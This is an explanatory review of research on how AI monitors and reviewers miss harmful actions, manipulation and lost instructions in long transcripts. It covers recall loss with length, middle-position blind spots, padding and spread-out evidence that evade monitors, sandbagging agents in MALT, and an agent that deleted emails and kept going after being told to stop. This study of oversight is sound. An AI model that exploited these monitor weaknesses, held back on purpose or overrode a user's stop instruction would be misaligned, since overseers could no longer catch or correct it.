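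If training helps create the bias, different training should change it. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracked a Tencent model, Hunyuan-A13B, during continued training on long texts. In inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model had the most trouble with facts between 30% and 80% of the way through, and the problem shrank as training went on. *LongCrafter* (2026) compared training datasets by placing the right document at different positions in a set of 20. Models trained on LongCrafter's data found the document almost every time, wherever it was. With two other datasets, accuracy fell as the document moved later, to about 71% for one model and 40% for another.

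### The curve changes shape

Veseli and colleagues tested six open models with context windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They put a relevant passage at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text and varied how much of the window the input filled, from 6% to 100%. Up to about half the window, the models did worst when the passage was in the middle. Beyond that, accuracy for passages at the start fell to the level of the middle or below, while accuracy for those at the end held up. When its window was full, Llama 3 70B was most accurate with the passage at the end, followed by the middle and then the start.

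This could explain why earlier studies disagreed. Studies that found a dip in the middle mostly used short inputs, while one that found none used about 100,000 tokens, which nearly filled many models' context windows. *HELMET* (2024), which tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, also found that models favoured the most recent text and often did better in the middle than at the start.

A transcript of 100,000 tokens fills 78% of a 128,000-token window but only 10% of a million-token one. If the same rule holds for the newest models, they would be weakest in the middle of such a transcript rather than at the start. This is an extrapolation, because Veseli and colleagues didn't test any models with a window that large.

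Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, found a different pattern. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and o3, up to 50 short factual sentences about a topic, asked for an open-ended account of it, and counted how many sentences from each quarter of the input appeared in the answer. The models used the first quarter most and the last quarter least. Putting the sentences in random order changed the results by only about 5%, so the pattern wasn't simply due to Wikipedia articles putting important facts first.

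The difference between the tasks may reconcile these findings, although neither team tested this. Veseli and colleagues asked about one fact, so a model failed only if it couldn't find or use that fact. In the other experiment, the models had to choose what to mention, and a model that works through its material from the top may have written a long enough answer before it reaches the end. In support of this, Tao and colleagues found that prompting the model to draw evenly on all parts of the input largely removed the imbalance, which suggests that the model could use the later sentences when asked. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't help, and made it use less of the input overall.

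Audit questions can resemble either task. "Did the chatbot misstate the stock?" is about one fact, while "was anyone manipulated?" requires the reviewer to decide which passages to mention. Asking the reviewer to comment on each part of the conversation may help with the second question.

Newer models also differ widely. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, hid invented facts at ten depths in shortened versions of Balzac's novels, with inputs up to each model's limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 found facts almost perfectly at every depth. ChatGPT-5-mini's accuracy fell to about 80% at the halfway point. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most pronounced U-shaped accuracy curve, and its accuracy on questions that required an inference from the facts dropped to nearly 50% in the middle.

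They also scattered ten facts through inputs that filled each model's window. ChatGPT-5-mini recovered all ten when most of them were near the two ends and none when they clustered around the middle, though each arrangement had only one quiz. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered at most 20% of the inference questions correctly even when the facts were near the ends. Scattered evidence can therefore be a problem even when it isn't concentrated in the middle, which could make gradual escalation harder to detect because its evidence is spread across the transcript.

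The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. When Ebrahimzadeh and Salili told ChatGPT-5-mini to admit ignorance rather than guess, its accuracy on stated facts at full length fell from 89% to 72%. An auditor who adds a similar instruction to avoid false accusations might miss more manipulation.

The text around the evidence also affects how much its position matters. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem, rather than a fact, at different positions in a long text. When the surrounding text was 64,000 tokens of other problems and their solutions, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of problems placed at the end but only 8% of those in the middle. When it was news and encyclopedia articles, the model did about equally well in both places. Three of four newer models did little worse in the middle when the surrounding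 problems came with solutions. When the solutions were left out, all four did worse in the middle, by 16 to 56 points depending on the model and the length.

Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. The models may have confused the target problem with its neighbours rather than failed to read it. Conversations also contain many similar statements near each other. If the camping shop's chatbot gives twenty correct stock figures and one false one, a reviewer might easily mix them up.

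The dip in the middle also persists in some recent models. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a specialised model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. With inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, all three did worst when the key sentence was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy was 80.4%. However, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that the position of the parts of a harmful request had little effect on models' safety behaviour.

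### Harmful sentences at the start, middle and end

Most of these experiments test whether a model can find a neutral fact. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tests whether it can find harmful sentences, which is closer to an audit. The sentences came from three collections of online posts and comments, labelled for hate speech, offensive language and toxicity. Each prompt contained a numbered mix of harmful and harmless sentences, and the model had to list the numbers of the harmful ones. The models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, all small by current standards.

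For the position test, each input was 1,500 tokens long, or roughly 50 sentences, and a quarter of it was harmful. Ghorbanpour and Fraser put the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third, or spread them throughout, and ran each arrangement 128 times. Recall was generally highest at the beginning, lower in the middle and lowest at the end. The exception was Mistral, which did slightly better in the middle than at the beginning on offensive language and toxicity. The results are presented in charts without exact figures, so the order is clearer than the size of the gaps.

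This pattern looks similar to the neglect of later material that Tao and colleagues found. It isn't a U, even though 1,500 tokens fill less than a fifth of Llama 3's window, where the results of Veseli and colleagues suggest a dip in the middle and a recovery at the end. Like Tao and colleagues' task, this one asks the model to go through a text and report many items, so the task may matter more here than the share of the window in use.

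A separate experiment spread harmful sentences throughout inputs of 600 to 6,000 tokens and varied their share from 5% to 50%. Recall fell as the inputs got longer and rose as harmful sentences became more common. Qwen and Mistral showed the same patterns at 15,000 and 30,000 tokens. Even the lowest share tested, 5%, is ten times the rate of one false claim in 200 messages (0.5%).

When the models saw sentences one at a time, they could recognise most of the harmful ones. Llama 3 caught 89% of the hate speech and 98% of the toxic comments, but it raised so many false alarms that its precision was only 48% and 28%, respectively. Its recall was lower in the long inputs. Adding harmless sentences while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed reduced both recall and precision. The models still estimated fairly well how many harmful sentences there were, but often picked the wrong ones.

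Openly harmful sentences were also easier to find than implicitly harmful ones, and manipulation is often implicit. But these inputs were random collections of sentences. The turns in a real conversation are connected, which might make a harmful turn easier to notice, or harder if it fits in well with what came before.

### What this could mean for an escalating conversation

None of these experiments moved the stages of an escalating conversation, so we can only infer how their results apply to one. In the crossword conversation, the rule against giving answers and the first harmless hints come near the start, the gradual shift from hints to letters comes in the middle, and the completed words come at the end. The reviewer's likely mistakes depend on which position effect it has.

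| Position effect | What the reviewer uses best | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Lost in the middle | The rule and the final answers | It notices that the chatbot broke its rule but not how the player brought this about |
| Strong recency, weak start | The final answers | It overlooks the rule, so giving answers looks like the app's normal service |
| Neglect of later material | The rule and the first hints | It reports that the chatbot kept to its rule |

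Neglecting the middle of this conversation may do the least damage to a simple verdict, because the reviewer can still compare the beginning with the end. It would do more damage to the explanation, since the player wears the chatbot down in the middle. If the reviewer neglects the end instead, even the simple verdict is likely to be wrong.

Some conversations go back to normal after the harm is done. Once the grid is full, the player might chat about otters for another hundred messages, which would leave the whole episode in the first half of the transcript and the last answers near the middle. A manipulator could prolong the chat on purpose, and Ebrahimzadeh and Salili warn that someone could hide information from an automated audit just by spreading it through a document. The timing of an in-conversation review could also matter. If the user asks for one straight after the last answer,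 the evidence is recent, but every further message pushes it back.

Testing these predictions is harder than moving a fact around in a text. An experimenter can't shuffle the player's requests, because their order makes the conversation an escalation. But they could keep the escalation intact and add harmless chat before it, after it or on both sides, keeping the total length the same. If a reviewer caught the escalation at the end of the transcript but missed it in the middle, its position would be the cause.

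## How detection changes as transcripts grow

An experimenter could also increase the total length. Suppose harmless chat expands a transcript from 20,000 tokens to 800,000, and the reviewer misses an escalation it caught in the shorter version. The cause may be the amount of text, regardless of where the escalation appears. Moving the evidence to a better place in the input can help with position bias, but it doesn't help much with a length effect, which lowers recall at every position.

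Researchers often call the decline in model performance on longer inputs "context rot". Willison (2025) traces the phrase to a Hacker News commenter who had noticed Gemini 2.5's output getting worse from around 100,000 tokens. Length is hard to isolate as the cause because longer tasks are usually harder too. For example, a conversation of 400 messages contains more claims for a reviewer to check, and possibly mix up, than one of 20.

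### Separating length from difficulty

In *Context Rot* (2025), researchers at Chroma, which makes a database that supplies models with selected passages, kept the task the same and changed only the amount of irrelevant text. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They hid one sentence in a collection of essays or scientific papers and asked a question that the sentence answered. In one case, the question was about the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, and the hidden sentence said it was to write every week. They repeated the test at eight lengths, with the sentence in 11 positions.

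The stronger models did well on short inputs, so the questions weren't too hard for them. Accuracy fell as the irrelevant text grew, and it fell faster when the hidden sentence was less similar to the question. The sentence's position made no notable difference in this test, so the decline was due to length. Audit questions tend to be the harder kind. For example, "Was anyone manipulated?" has very little in common with "we've almost sold out of this tent", so the reviewer has to infer the connection.

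Chroma also added sentences that resembled the answer but were wrong, such as advice from a professor instead of a classmate. Adding one such sentence lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further, especially in long inputs. GPT models often gave a confident wrong answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to respond that they could find no answer. In an audit, a confident wrong answer might mean flagging the wrong message, and finding no answer might mean clearing a manipulated conversation.

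All 18 models did better when the researchers shuffled the surrounding sentences than when they left the essays in their natural order. A connected conversation may therefore be harder to search than Ghorbanpour and Fraser's random collections of sentences, though the reason is unclear.

The Chroma test most relevant to self-review used 306 questions about past chats between a user and an assistant. One question was how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes. The full chat histories averaged 113,000 tokens, and short versions with only the relevant parts averaged 300. Every model did better with the short versions. Reasoning before answering narrowed the gap but didn't close it. On the gardening question, Claude Sonnet 4 answered without reasoning and said the chat history didn't give the two dates, although it gave both.

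This comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of length, because a model given only the 300 relevant tokens doesn't have to search for them. Du and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that difference. According to the reference page *Context Rot*, performance in their tests fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly. It still fell when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank space or masked it so the models couldn't use it. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that shorter inputs work better, but these results support the same conclusion.

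An agent following detailed audit instructions can also do worse as its context grows. In *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini audited code using the same task and 24 checks each time. It passed 8 of 10 runs with about 11,000 characters of surrounding context, but only 3 of 10 with about 299,000 characters, or roughly 75,000 tokens. Ten runs per condition are too few to show how large the effect is.

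### How much newer models have improved

A model with a large context window doesn't necessarily use all of it well, as Mai and Attia (2025) point out in *HELM Long Context*, which introduces an independent leaderboard at Stanford. One of the leaderboard's tests is MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The model reads a long conversation in which the user makes several very similar requests, then has to reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third poem about herons. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) collects scores on a version of this test with inputs of up to a million tokens.

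| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% |

The scores come from different testers, and GPT-5.4's covers inputs of 512,000 tokens or more, so comparisons between companies are rough. Anthropic also ran the two Claude 4.6 models at their highest reasoning setting, but the rise from 18.5% to 76.0% within the Claude family is still large enough to take seriously.

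A different test, GraphWalks, lists the links in a network of randomly named points and has the model follow them from a starting point. The F1 score penalizes both missed points and wrongly listed ones, and 100 is perfect. The website Agentpedia reports results from Anthropic's June 2026 system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 at 256,000 tokens to 68.1 at a million, and the newer Claude Mythos 5 fell less, from 91.1 to 79.4. Length itself may not explain the whole drop, because longer GraphWalks inputs also contain bigger networks, which make the task harder.

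Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens on a simpler version of the test, in which the model only has to find the points that link directly to a given one. It did much worse at that length on the harder version, where it had to follow a chain of links. Its results on the harder version used the highest effort setting, according to jc-aiwiki, so an audit at a lower setting might do worse.

Comparing later models is difficult because the tests keep changing. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists only one long-context test, ProgramBench. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as staying focused "across millions of tokens" in long-running tasks. This is encouraging, but staying on task is a different skill from noticing something wrong in a transcript that long.

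Some systems handle even longer histories by searching them instead of reading them all at once. Scroll, a system described in *Context as an Environment* (2026), keeps the history in a permanent log, which the model Qwen3.8-Max searches by writing code. On a benchmark of ten-million-token conversations, Scroll scored 92.5 out of 100 on questions about facts that had changed and 88.1 on resolving contradictions, but only 70.5 on summaries, for which a few well-chosen searches may not be enough.

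### Harmful actions in transcripts of up to a million tokens

These tests all tell the model what to find, but a reviewer looking for manipulation has to notice something that nobody has pointed out. In *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026), Martin and Roger tested whether Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as monitors, notice dangerous actions in long transcripts of coding agents. They note that such transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier benchmarks rarely went beyond 100,000.

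Martin and Roger built two kinds of test:

- **Inserted actions.** They took a harmless session from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and added a harmful command to one of the agent's actions. The command either sent some of the user's data to an outside server or downloaded a program and ran it. A reader who looked at the command would see that it was wrong.
- **Padded transcripts.** They took a transcript from MonitorBench, a dataset of subtler sabotage, in which an agent maliciously disabled a firewall. They then joined it to harmless Claude Code sessions, either in front of it or on both sides.

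The monitors' prompt was similar to one that Anthropic uses to review sessions after they end. It listed the kinds of harm to flag, including actions against the user's intent, weakened security, sabotage, deception and undermining oversight. The transcript came next, followed by advice to be suspicious but balanced. The monitor had to give its verdict, true or false, on the first line of its response, so a model that doesn't reason privately before it replies had to decide before writing out any reasoning.

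Martin and Roger adjusted the prompt for each model until its false-positive rate on clean transcripts was below 2%. This prevents a monitor from getting high recall by flagging nearly everything. They didn't measure the false-positive rate precisely, so their comparisons of one model at different transcript lengths are more reliable than their comparisons between models.

With 800,000 tokens of harmless activity placed before the MonitorBench transcripts, the monitors missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. These ratios don't show how far recall fell, because that also depends on each monitor's original miss rate. For example, recall would fall from 99% to 70% if a monitor's miss rate rose thirtyfold from 1%, and from 70% to 40% if it doubled from 30%.

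In this test, the sabotage was at the end of the input, where many models find facts most easily. The MonitorBench transcript was unchanged, so it was no harder to understand. This is strong evidence that a longer input can lower recall, even when the sabotage is in a favourable place.

When Martin and Roger moved the inserted commands through a long transcript, the monitors, particularly one that answered without reasoning, had the most trouble with commands in the middle. None of the three monitors caught every inserted command in the long transcripts, although these were the obvious cases. On the subtler MonitorBench cases, the non-reasoning model's detection rate fell to 5% when 500,000 tokens of harmless activity came before the sabotage and 100,000 came after it. That put the sabotage about five-sixths of the way through, so a reviewer can neglect material well past the midpoint.

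Opus 4.6 lost much less recall when it reasoned first. More reasoning usually raised recall in the other tests too, but Opus 4.6 didn't use a larger reasoning budget when it had one, and GPT-5.4 gained nothing from extra reasoning when all the padding came before the sabotage.

Chroma found no position effect on a simpler task, perhaps because the model had a more specific description of what to find. A question about a classmate's writing advice identifies the sentence to look for, whereas a monitor given a list of harms such as sabotage and deception has much less to match against a particular command.

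All three monitors now have successors, which may miss fewer dangerous actions, but better scores on search tests don't establish that. Opus 4.6 had the highest MRCR score in the table above and still missed more sabotage in longer transcripts.

The experiment also provides little evidence about self-review. Claude Code runs on Claude models, so Opus 4.6 may have been reading work that it or a closely related model had produced, but Martin and Roger didn't test whether authorship mattered. The monitors received the transcripts as documents to judge, as in fresh-context review. They looked for harmful computer commands and didn't have to decide whether a flattering or alarming message had manipulated anyone.

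### Reminders, repeated checks and extra training

The monitors could identify the inserted commands when the transcript ended right after them, so Martin and Roger tried adding a reminder after every tool call to look for malicious actions. A reminder next to an action, unlike an instruction at the end of the transcript, may let the model assess the action while it is recent.

The reminders helped monitors catch the obvious commands, but they didn't help with the subtler MonitorBench cases when 300,000 tokens of harmless activity came before and another 300,000 came after. This is possibly because prompting a model to look again doesn't help if it can't recognize what is wrong with the action.

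Repeated checks were more promising. The monitor receives everything up to one action and gives a verdict, then receives everything up to a later action and gives another. At least some of the checks then have a harmful action near the end of the input. Detection improved as the checks became more frequent. The checks don't have to happen during the session, because software can cut a finished transcript at the same points.

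The main drawback of repeated checks is the amount of reading, since each check rereads the transcript from the start. In a transcript of 800,000 tokens, a check after every 100,000 tokens means reading 100,000 + 200,000 + ... + 800,000 tokens, or 3.6 million in total, which is 4.5 times as many as one full reading. If the session consists of 1,000 actions of 800 tokens each, a check after every action means reading about 400 million tokens, or 500 times as many as one full reading. Each check is also another opportunity for a false alarm.

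Martin and Roger also fine-tuned GPT-4.1, training it further on task-specific examples with inputs of 65,000 tokens. One set of examples consisted of real transcripts with artificial one-line attacks. The model got much better at finding inserted commands, which closely resembled its training examples, but its improvement on padded MonitorBench transcripts wasn't statistically significant.

The other training set contained no attacks. It contained artificial records, such as a log of company spending, along with a policy on which employees needed approval for which purchases, and the model had to find violations. Training on it made the model slightly better on inserted commands but worse on padded MonitorBench transcripts. Adding more varied logs didn't help. Martin and Roger take the first result as a sign that models could do better at this kind of task, but they don't consider either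 dataset good enough to train a monitor.

*ACC* (2026) suggests one reason why experience with long tasks may not make a model good at reviewing them. Agents are usually trained to predict their own reasoning and next action, with tool results serving only as context. The next action normally depends on the latest result, so this training gives them little practice in combining evidence from many turns. *TrajLong* (2026) describes training data designed to fill this gap. Its exercises, built from real agent sessions, involve finding one item in a long record, combining evidence from several places and tracking changes, but neither paper's approach targets manipulation.

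Better instructions might help more than extra training in some cases. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tested nine models on short sessions in which an assistant might reveal another customer's data. In the easiest cases, the leaked value was plainly the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. The models still averaged only 58.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When the prompt told them to check whether the value suited the question, the average rose to 83.8%. Xu didn't test long transcripts, but the result suggests that reminding a model to look for false claims of scarcity might work better than reminding it to look for harm in general.

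### Manipulation spread over a whole transcript

Every harmful act in Martin and Roger's experiments occupied a short section of the transcript. They suggest that attacks spread over the full length could be even harder to detect, but leave testing this to future work. For gradual manipulation, this is the most important gap in their evidence.

They may well be right, but that depends on how much of the evidence a reviewer needs. Suppose a manipulated conversation contains five relevant passages and the reviewer has an independent chance of noticing each one. The table uses invented figures to show the chance of detection if the reviewer needs any one of the passages, at least three, or all five.

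| Chance of noticing each passage | Any one is enough | At least three needed | All five needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99.1% | 59.0% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 83.7% | 16.8% |
| 50% | 96.9% | 50.0% | 3.1% |

If the camping shop's chatbot invents a shortage five times, any one of those claims is enough to expose it, so a reviewer that misses half of them still catches the manipulation. If five harmless-looking replies reveal a problem only when read together, paying slightly less attention to each can lead the reviewer to the wrong verdict. The crossword conversation falls between these cases. The reviewer needs the rule against giving answers and enough of the later messages to see that the chatbot broke it, but it doesn't need every hint.

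A gradual case can also grow in two ways. The crossword player might take forty messages to get the answers but surround them with hundreds of messages about otters. This resembles Martin and Roger's padding, so their results are at least a rough guide. Or the player might spread the same progress over 400 messages, each request going only slightly further than the last. Then no short section would look suspicious by itself, and a repeated check that makes the latest message easier to notice may not help much.

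Later work addresses parts of this problem. Xu reports that Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) found that a monitor that tracked suspicious connections between changes to a program detected gradual attacks substantially better than monitors that just received more history. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) similarly proposes checking whether an agent's session so far has departed from the assigned goal, instead of judging each step alone. The split-task results from Pramod and colleagues, based on 1,165 transcripts, can't be compared with Martin and Roger's to measure the effect of length, because the tasks are different.

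Experiments on agents carrying out tasks suggest that success depends on the number of connected steps as well as the number of tokens. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested tasks of 2 to 32 steps and found that the odds of success fell by about 36% each time the number of steps doubled. Adding filler lowered success overall, but the rate of decline stayed about the same. It also stayed about the same when the agent received all the operations in a single prompt. *ProgramDistill* (2026) had nine models repair web applications, and tasks with a larger number of dependent repairs were harder even when the inputs were of similar length.

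Reviewing steps that someone else has taken may be easier than carrying them out, but the reviewer still has to work out how each message changed the situation for the next one. Benchmarks are starting to measure that ability on its own. *StateBench* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tests how well models keep track of people and things as they change over a long document. In some tracking problems, only the latest update matters, whereas an audit also depends on the earlier ones.

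## Reviewing in pieces or from a summary

If reviewers miss more as transcripts grow, they could review each transcript in pieces or from a summary, but both methods can hide gradual escalation. A reviewer can read twenty messages well, but each set of twenty may look harmless on its own. A summary shows the start and end of a conversation together, but it may leave out the details that show how much changed in between.

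### One piece at a time

A small experiment in 2026 compared piece-by-piece review with whole-transcript review on MALT, a collection of agent transcripts from METR, which evaluates AI models. The 553 transcripts were at most 150,000 tokens long. The agent behaved normally in 293 of them and held back on purpose in most of the others, for example by pretending to be a weaker model. GPT-4.1 mini scored every transcript for deception from 0 to 100, once as a whole and once in pieces of 20 consecutive messages. In the piece-by-piece review, a transcript's score was the highest score among its pieces. The flagging threshold was 50.

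Reviewing in pieces caught about 93% of the deliberately partial solutions that GPT-4.1 mini had missed when it read whole transcripts. It also caught 86% of the missed imitations of a weaker model and 45% of the missed refusals, but very little extra sabotage. It raised no false alarms and did worse than whole-transcript review on only one transcript. The whole transcripts had fit easily within GPT-4.1 mini's million-token window.

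Neither method caught any of the 17 transcripts in which the agent gave up early or any of the 53 in which it reasoned about the task in unnecessary ways. An agent that gives up early may leave no suspicious passage to find, because the problem is the work it didn't do.

The experimenters suspect that reviewing in pieces helps when the evidence is concentrated in one stretch of the transcript, though they didn't measure this. Using the highest score suits such cases but does little for gradual escalation, because there may be no piece with a high score. A piece from the middle of the crossword conversation might start when the player knows two letters of a word and end when the player knows four. Software can begin every piece with the rule against giving answers, which would help the reviewer notice that the chatbot broke it. But the reviewer still wouldn't know that the player had begun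 by asking for a hint.

Using the highest score also gives every piece a chance to cause a false alarm. If a reviewer wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag about 40% of harmless 50-piece transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Raising the threshold would prevent some of these false alarms, but it would also discard mild evidence, which may be all that a transcript of gradual manipulation contains.

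Longer pieces would show more of the pattern, but they can have a different drawback. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) had six models approve or reject an agent's planned actions. In one set of tests, the agent worked for an online shop. The last action was either correct or contained an error, such as cancelling the wrong customer's order, and the reviewing model saw it alone or with up to seven of the actions before it. The table shows two of the models. They had different prompts, so it is better to compare rows than to compare the models.

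| Actions reviewed together | Llama 3.3 70B: errors caught | Llama 3.3 70B: correct plans rejected | Claude Opus 4.8: errors caught | Claude Opus 4.8: correct plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 98.5% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 100% | 19.4% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 100% | 74.2% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |

When it reviewed eight actions, Opus 4.8 caught every error only because it rejected every plan. All six models were best at telling good plans from bad ones when they reviewed one or two actions. The shop tests had only 31 correct plans, so the rejection rates are rough, but the trend is clear.

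Most of this effect came from missing information rather than the amount of text. The agent hadn't carried out the actions yet, so a reviewer given eight of them lacked the results of the first seven. When Han and colleagues supplied those results, Llama's rejections of correct plans fell from 93.5% to 29.0%. Adding irrelevant text had no such effect. A finished transcript already contains the results, so longer pieces should cause less trouble, provided the software keeps related evidence together. If the camping shop's stock list is in one piece and the chatbot's claim about it is in the next, neither reviewer can tell that the claim is false.

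### Carrying a record forward

Another option is to go through the transcript in order and keep a record of what has happened so far. The monitor in *Beyond Suspicious Steps* starts with a list of what the agent has to achieve, which a model derives from the user's request. At each step, a model reads the latest action and its result, along with the earlier steps and the record. It then fills in set fields on whether the agent is staying within its role, pursuing the assigned goal and relying on real evidence. Fixed formulas turn these fields into a deviation score *u* for the step and a running score *s*:

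*s*(now) = γ × *s*(previous step) + *u*(now)

Here γ, which is between 0 and 1, determines how much of the past the monitor keeps. Either score can trigger an alarm. Suppose γ is 0.8, the alarm for the running score is at 0.6, and every step deviates by 0.2. The running score goes 0.20, 0.36, 0.49, 0.59, 0.67, so the alarm comes at the fifth step, although no step was worse than the one before. If every step deviates by only 0.1, the running score never gets past 0.5. These settings are invented, but any γ below 1 lets a small enough deviation continue indefinitely without an alarm.

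When GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B read the steps, the monitor's F1 score was above 93% on sessions that drifted away from the user's task, and it left at least 95.8% of harmless sessions alone. In a preliminary test on attacks that used only ordinary tools, the best single-step measure had an AUROC of 0.73, while ratings of role, goal and evidence for completed sessions reached 0.97 to 0.99.

The monitor did much worse, with a median F1 score of 18.2%, on sessions in which the agent looked busy but left something unfinished, or kept going after it had finished. Detecting these failures depended on whether the transcript showed that the task was complete. The sessions were also very short, averaging 7.9 steps. Giving the model all the earlier steps is easy at that length, but over hundreds of steps it would bring back the problem that reviewing in pieces is meant to solve.

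### What a summary leaves out

A summary can include something the transcript doesn't support or leave out something that matters. To find unsupported claims, a reader can check each sentence of the summary against the transcript. For an omission there is no summary sentence to start from, so the reader has to go through the transcript and decide, for each message, whether the summary covers it and whether it should. Any summary leaves out most of the original, so a missing detail isn't necessarily a mistake.

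Suppose a model summarises the crossword conversation like this:

> The player worked through the crossword with the chatbot's help. The chatbot offered hints, reworded the ones that were unclear and confirmed some letters. The player finished the grid and thanked the chatbot.

Every statement in the summary is true, so checking it sentence by sentence would find no errors. But it mentions the letters without saying how many there were, and it leaves out the order of the requests. This hides the escalation and makes the chatbot seem to have given the same moderate amount of help throughout. A reviewer who knows the rule against giving answers might well decide that the chatbot followed it.

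Comparing the summary with the full transcript might not reveal the problem either, because models can be bad at noticing missing text. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to code. They gave 14 models the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing. The inputs averaged only 5,000 tokens, and a simple program could have done the task perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on the code changes.

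The task became much easier when the researchers inserted stray lines instead of removing original ones. GPT-4.1 mini scored 30.2% at finding missing lines of poetry but about 99.5% at finding inserted lines from *Harry Potter*. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for an auditor looking for one crucial omission.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the attention mechanism is partly responsible, because a missing line leaves no tokens for the model to attend to. When they put a marker in each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%. The improvement fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a marker also shows the model where to look, which would help a human reader too.

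The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably find more of the missing lines. But noticing that a summary lacks an important fact is harder, because the summary uses different words from the original. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that check AI-written clinical notes. A panel confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses in the notes and 24.6% of the suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. Markers can't solve this problem, because placing them requires already knowing where the omissions are.

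A list of things to check may help. In the same work, an automated search for a better judging prompt produced one that had the judge go through required items one by one. The judge can then check whether each item is present instead of having to notice what is missing. For the crossword, an auditor could ask how many letters the chatbot confirmed and when. Neither answer is in the summary above, so the auditor would know to go back to the transcript.

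### How compaction loses instructions

Compaction can also leave a reviewer with only a summary of the earlier messages. The software that runs an agent usually prompts the model to write this summary once the session fills 90% to 95% of the context window. A long session can be compacted many times, and each new summary draws on the previous one.

In a well-known incident in February 2026, Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. According to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she had added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction got lost. The agent started deleting emails in bulk and carried on after she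 told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer.

The explanation is Yue's own, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced the same effect in an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and instruction. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of these the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13.

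A model reviewing such a session from within the conversation would read the compacted version. It might find a request to clean up an inbox and an agent that had done so, with no sign of a broken instruction. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes between a constraint that compaction deletes and one that a model neglects in a long input. Prompting the model to look again may help with neglect but can't restore deleted text.

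Wang and colleagues also inserted instructions of this kind into chats, agent sessions and research sessions of about 100,000 tokens. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of them. GPT-5.4 mini, which they tested on longer histories, kept between 6.7% and 98% depending on the setting. Some systems kept about 90% in agent sessions of 10,000 tokens, but the share fell as the sessions got longer. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that a model summarising 96,000 tokens tends to write short and inconsistent summaries. The summarising model therefore has some of the same trouble with length as a reviewer reading the whole transcript.

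An instruction's position in the history also mattered. Most of the summarising models kept later instructions more often, without the dip in the middle that Liu and colleagues found when models answered questions. The agent sessions, which were full of tool calls, didn't follow this pattern. Wang and colleagues think late instructions benefit from being close to the request for a summary, which comes at the end. In support of this, halving the history helped instructions at the start and in the middle but not at the end. If the same applies to other content, a summary of an escalating conversation would favour the late messages and lose the early ones that show how it began.

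Newer and larger models do better, but they are still not reliable. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents the task of rebuilding a program from scratch, with rules against copying the original, wrapping it in new code, or using the internet. Although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.8, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7.

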